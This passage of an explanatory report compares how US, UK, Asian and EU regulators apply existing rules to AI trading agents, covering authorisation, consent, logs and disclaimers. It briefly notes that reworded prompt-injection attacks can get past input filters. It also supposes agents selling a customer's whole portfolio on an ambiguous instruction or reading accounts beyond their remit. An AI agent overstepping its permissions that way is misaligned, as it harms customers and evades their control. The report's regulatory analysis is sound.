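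He did name some areas for possible rulemaking, including how the definition of a broker-dealer applies to software through which people trade. If turning a customer's request into an order makes a company that sells trading agents a broker, the company must register and follow the same rules as other brokers. If the SEC instead treats the agent as an ordinary software interface, most of those rules won't apply to the company. Any decision would come from a very small commission, since Commissioner Hester Peirce's resignation in October left only Atkins and one other member, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026).

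In the meantime, SEC examiners inspect brokers and advisers under the existing rules. Their priorities for fiscal 2027, published on 23 October, include fee conflicts, Regulation Best Interest and defences against AI-powered cyberattacks (Almazora, 2026, *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*). The priorities document also replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in places. The new term is not evidence of a legal change, since the SEC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* (2026) carried a disclaimer that staff statements of this kind have no legal force and create no new obligations.

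Examiners can demand records and report violations. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of a new SEC handbook on examinations, firms generally have two weeks to produce the first set of documents and 30 days to answer a letter listing deficiencies. If examiners ask in November about a trade that an agent made in March, and the only copy of the agent's context was with a model provider that deletes requests after 30 days, the firm won't be able to recover it within two weeks. Firms should therefore keep the logs themselves and practise retrieving them.

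A recent SEC settlement is also relevant to the disclaimers that accompany many agents. In October the investment adviser Snowden Capital agreed to pay about $365,000, including a $100,000 penalty, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC had objected to undisclosed conflicts of interest and to clauses that could make clients believe they had given up rights they can't legally waive. The case did not involve AI and arose under the law for advisers, not brokers. But an adviser that offers an agent and disclaims all responsibility for it could face the same objection to its disclaimer.

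### What Britain's FCA expects of firms

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI*, published on 24 November 2026, covers financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. It explains how existing rules apply and adds no new ones. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes the FCA's position on AI as "No new AI rules".

Under the existing Senior Managers Regime, named individuals are accountable for particular areas of a firm. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether they built the AI system or bought it. If a bank's agent pays the wrong person, for example, the manager in charge of payments can't avoid responsibility simply by blaming the vendor. The FCA also expects firms and senior managers to understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks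 it creates, and which controls would work both in real time and under stress.

The Consumer Duty, another binding rule, requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, give them the information they need and help them pursue their financial goals. It can apply even when an agent stays within its permissions. If a customer asks for a safer portfolio and the firm's agent sells everything, the firm would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, because ambiguous instructions are a well-known problem. A leak may also breach the duty, but UK data protection law, which the Information Commissioner's Office enforces, addresses leaks more directly.

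The FCA gives more attention than FINRA to agents that customers bring themselves. Suppose a customer's agent asks a British broker to sell £30,000 of her shares. According to Albu, firms should work out how to establish:

- that they are dealing with an agent
- what the customer has consented to
- what the agent is allowed to do
- how she can get support if something goes wrong

An ordinary order contains none of this information. A signed mandate, like those AP2 uses for purchases, could supply the second and third items. The first may be the hardest to establish when the agent operates the broker's website while the customer is logged in.

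The FCA also asks firms to consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on. It hasn't told them to accept or refuse such payments, so two banks could reasonably make different decisions, and a customer may not learn what her bank decided until a payment fails.

In separate guidance for consumers, the FCA describes several ways to give an agent authority, such as approving each transaction or letting the agent act within preset limits, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). The FCA also encourages consumers to check what protection they have if a transaction goes wrong and to think about what information they disclose to the agent. This advice is sensible but hard to follow if a customer doesn't know that her agent, which trades in only one account,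 can read all of them.

### When a technology company needs authorisation

A company needs the FCA's authorisation to carry out certain financial activities in the UK. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, reported the FCA's warning that a company carrying out these activities needs authorisation even if it describes itself as a technology provider.

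The activities that Albu lists cover much of what a personal finance agent might do:

| What the agent does for a customer | Activity that may need authorisation |
|---|---|
| Collects her balances from several banks | Account information services |
| Pays her bills or moves her savings | Payment services |
| Recommends a fund that suits her age and income | Financial advice |
| Finds a lender and arranges a loan | Credit broking |
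| Encourages her to buy a particular investment | Financial promotion |

An agent that chooses and places share trades may also be managing investments, which is another regulated activity.

A company can come to need authorisation by adding features to a product. An app that only displays share prices probably doesn't need authorisation. If one update lets it recommend shares to each user, and the next lets it buy them, the company has to reassess whether it needs authorisation each time. The FCA intends to keep assessing agent products as they change.

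Personal context can also turn general information into something closer to advice. A chatbot that tells an unknown user that index funds usually have low fees is giving general information. But if it has stored that a customer is 62, has £80,000 in savings and plans to retire soon, and it names one fund when she asks what to do with the money, the reply looks much more like a personal recommendation. The FCA acknowledges that a model's personalised context can complicate these questions.

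Someone who writes an agent to manage her own savings probably doesn't need authorisation, because the requirement applies to activities carried out by way of business, which the FCA's Mills Review explains as acting continuously and for commercial purposes. The review raises more concern about general-purpose chatbots, which can influence a consumer's decision without clearly carrying out a regulated activity. In its survey, about 26% of UK adults trusted tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, but few knew that formal compensation routes wouldn't apply. The review recommended that the FCA study this use within three to six months and then decide whether to change its guidance or ask the government to change the scope of regulation.

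Legislation sets the boundary, so the FCA can't move it. It can act against companies that provide regulated services without authorisation, and says it will if necessary. It also expects AI providers to give clear and consistent disclaimers about the limits of the financial information their models produce. Unlike many brokers' disclaimers, these should come with safeguards in the product.

### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

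British firms have mostly supported the decision not to write special rules for AI, but many have found it hard to apply the general ones. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, reports that a committee of MPs asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) followed on 19 October, with examples of good and poor practice from its supervision of firms and its testing programmes. It covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep working through disruptions).

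*FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA also used examples of good and poor practice to argue that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision of firms' AI and advises firms to compare each use with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. For an agent, that evidence could include a record of its permissions, its test results and who can stop it.

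A firm may copy an example of good practice without checking whether it suits its own agent. If the FCA praised a bank for having staff approve every payment over £1,000, another bank might adopt the same threshold even though its agent makes hundreds of small payments a day and most of the risk lies in those.

In October the FCA issued a joint statement on personal AI agents with the other three members of the DRCF, which regulate data protection, competition and communications. A company that offers a trading agent may have to satisfy more than one of the four regulators, for example if the agent sends a customer's holdings to an advertiser that pays to have its funds recommended. The FCA also plans an Agentic Policy Sprint, in which firms, technology providers and policymakers will work on agents together.

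### The Financial Stability Board, Singapore, Hong Kong and the EU

The Financial Stability Board warned in June 2026 about agents' unauthorised actions, but it cannot bind firms. It published its sound practices for adopting AI as a consultation, and national regulators decide how to act on the result. The Mills Review found that the board and IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, are following AI closely but aren't yet trying to set comprehensive standards. IOSCO has instead produced a toolkit for supervisors. A broker that operates in several countries therefore still has to compare each country's rules.

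In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions that explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. Riskier systems would face stricter controls. An agent that trades clients' money would need much more testing and oversight than one that drafts meeting notes, even if both used the same model. The authority's guidelines aren't law, but it can consider a firm's failure to follow them when it assesses the firm's risk.

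Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission issued a circular on language models to licensed firms in November 2024. The circular treats investment recommendations, advice and research for clients as high-risk uses. For these, a person should check the model's output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client. Firms must also manage cybersecurity and data risks and supervise outside providers. The human check works well for a written recommendation, but it is harder to apply to an agent that might take 50 steps before it produces anything for a client to read. A person who checks only the final message could miss an improper search or an unnecessary file.

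The EU's AI Act is binding, but little of it concerns trading. Its list of high-risk systems includes those that assess people's creditworthiness or price their life and health insurance, but not those that trade shares. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that the act had created uncertainty about how the EU will treat agents in finance.

MiFID II, an EU law from 2014, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human intervention. This would cover many AI agents that trade for an investment firm. The firm must have trading limits and controls that prevent erroneous orders, and must tell its regulator that it uses algorithmic trading. The EU's data protection and market abuse laws cover much of the risk that an agent will disclose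 confidential information, since they restrict the disclosure of personal and inside information whether or not AI is involved.

### How the requirements compare

| Source | Binding? | Unwanted actions | Confidential information | Customers' own agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA's oversight reports | No, but its rules are | Suggests no access to trading, payments or account changes | Suggests narrow access | Mainly about firms' own use |
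| SEC rules on market access and privacy | Yes | Require checks on orders | Require protection of customer data and notice of breaches | Cover the orders and the broker's data, but not what the agent does elsewhere |
| FCA's page on agents | No, but the rules it explains are | Firms must understand an agent's autonomy and control its risks | Warns consumers about what they disclose | Asks firms to establish identity, consent and permissions |
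| Singapore's proposed guidelines | No | Stricter controls for riskier systems | Include data management | Mainly about firms' own use |
| Hong Kong's circular | Sets conduct expected of licensed firms | A person checks advice before clients receive it | Includes cybersecurity and data risks | Mainly about firms' own use |
| EU trading and data laws | Yes | Require limits on algorithmic trading | Restrict disclosure of personal and inside information | Firms must control orders from clients with direct access to an exchange |

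A firm that operates in all these places could reasonably start by following the strictest requirement at each step. It could keep a list of its agents as Singapore proposed, set the order limits that the SEC and the EU require, and prepare for customers' agents as the FCA asks. None of this would conflict with FINRA's suggestions, except that a trading agent needs access to trading.

### Whether technology-neutral rules are enough

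A technology-neutral rule applies to what a firm does, whatever tools it uses. Most of the regulators above rely on such rules, and many firms want them to keep doing so. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, published on the UK government's website, supports this approach over special regimes for AI. The Mills Review concluded that the UK framework remains fit for purpose, and no firm that contributed to it wanted to change how senior managers are held accountable.

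One argument for neutral rules is that it makes no difference to a customer whether an employee, a faulty spreadsheet or an agent sent her account statement to a stranger. A rule against the disclosure covers all three. A special rule for agents would have to define an agent, and a company could avoid the rule by designing a product just outside the definition.

Detailed rules can also become outdated quickly. The Mills Review counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and July 2026. If a regulator had required every agent to have an input filter against prompt injection, firms would have had to keep using one even after Ma and colleagues showed that reworded attacks can get past such filters. A rule requiring firms to protect customers' data lets them switch to a better defence without waiting for the regulator.

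Critics of neutral rules can reply that such rules are of little use if firms don't know how to follow them. TheCityUK, which represents Britain's financial services industry, reports in *FCA review into the long term impact of AI* that its members wanted targeted clarification of how existing frameworks apply, particularly where unregulated technology companies are involved. Some members favoured non-binding examples, while others wanted any clarification to address clearly evidenced problems. MPs on the Treasury Committee weren't confident that the UK financial system was prepared for a major AI incident, according to Insurance Business' *FCA launches forward-looking review as 'agentic AI' reshapes financial services*.

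Better guidance can clarify unclear rules, but it can't fix problems caused by the assumptions behind them. Many rules assume that a customer consents to a particular transaction. If she authorises an agent in January and it has made 1,000 trades by June, it is doubtful that her consent still means much, especially if her circumstances have changed. The Mills Review acknowledges that one-off consent may not be enough for an agent that acts continuously. It expects existing rules to work well while AI helps people decide, but less well once people only approve or observe what it does. The Bank of England's survey found that few firms have reached that last stage so far.

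Rules for individual firms can also fail to cover risks that arise across many firms. Suppose 50 brokers each have 1,000 customers whose agents use the same model. A false report appears, and every agent sells $2,000 of the same small company's shares. That is $100 million of sales within minutes, which could crash the price. Yet each order is within the customer's limit, and no broker has broken a rule. A regulator that sees orders from all 50 brokers could detect the pattern, but only if the orders are marked as coming from agents and the regulator knows which model those agents use.

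In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins (2026) used the history of electronic trading systems to argue for flexibility. In the late 1990s, these systems didn't fit the existing rules for exchanges. Atkins recalled that the SEC first dealt with them case by case for several years, then adopted Regulation ATS, which let them operate under the lighter rules for broker-dealers. The SEC made room for a new technology by writing a new regulation, so the example also supports the case for specific rules for agents.

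Technology-neutral rules seem adequate for an agent that a broker runs itself. The broker is already responsible for its trades and leaks, and it can see the agent's context, restrict its tools and keep its logs. Examples of good practice would probably help the broker more than a new law. The case for new rules is much stronger when a customer brings an outside agent. The broker may not know that an agent placed the order or what limits the customer set, and the company that supplied the agent may not be supervised by any financial regulator. If the law doesn't cover that company, guidance can't create duties for it.

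A new rule for such agents could be fairly narrow, requiring an agent to identify itself to the broker and carry proof of its permissions, which the customer could withdraw at any time. The Mills Review recommends that the FCA develop a "trusted agent protocol" along these lines. Regulators in different countries would have to agree on it, since a customer in London may use an agent from a US company to trade through a broker in a third country.
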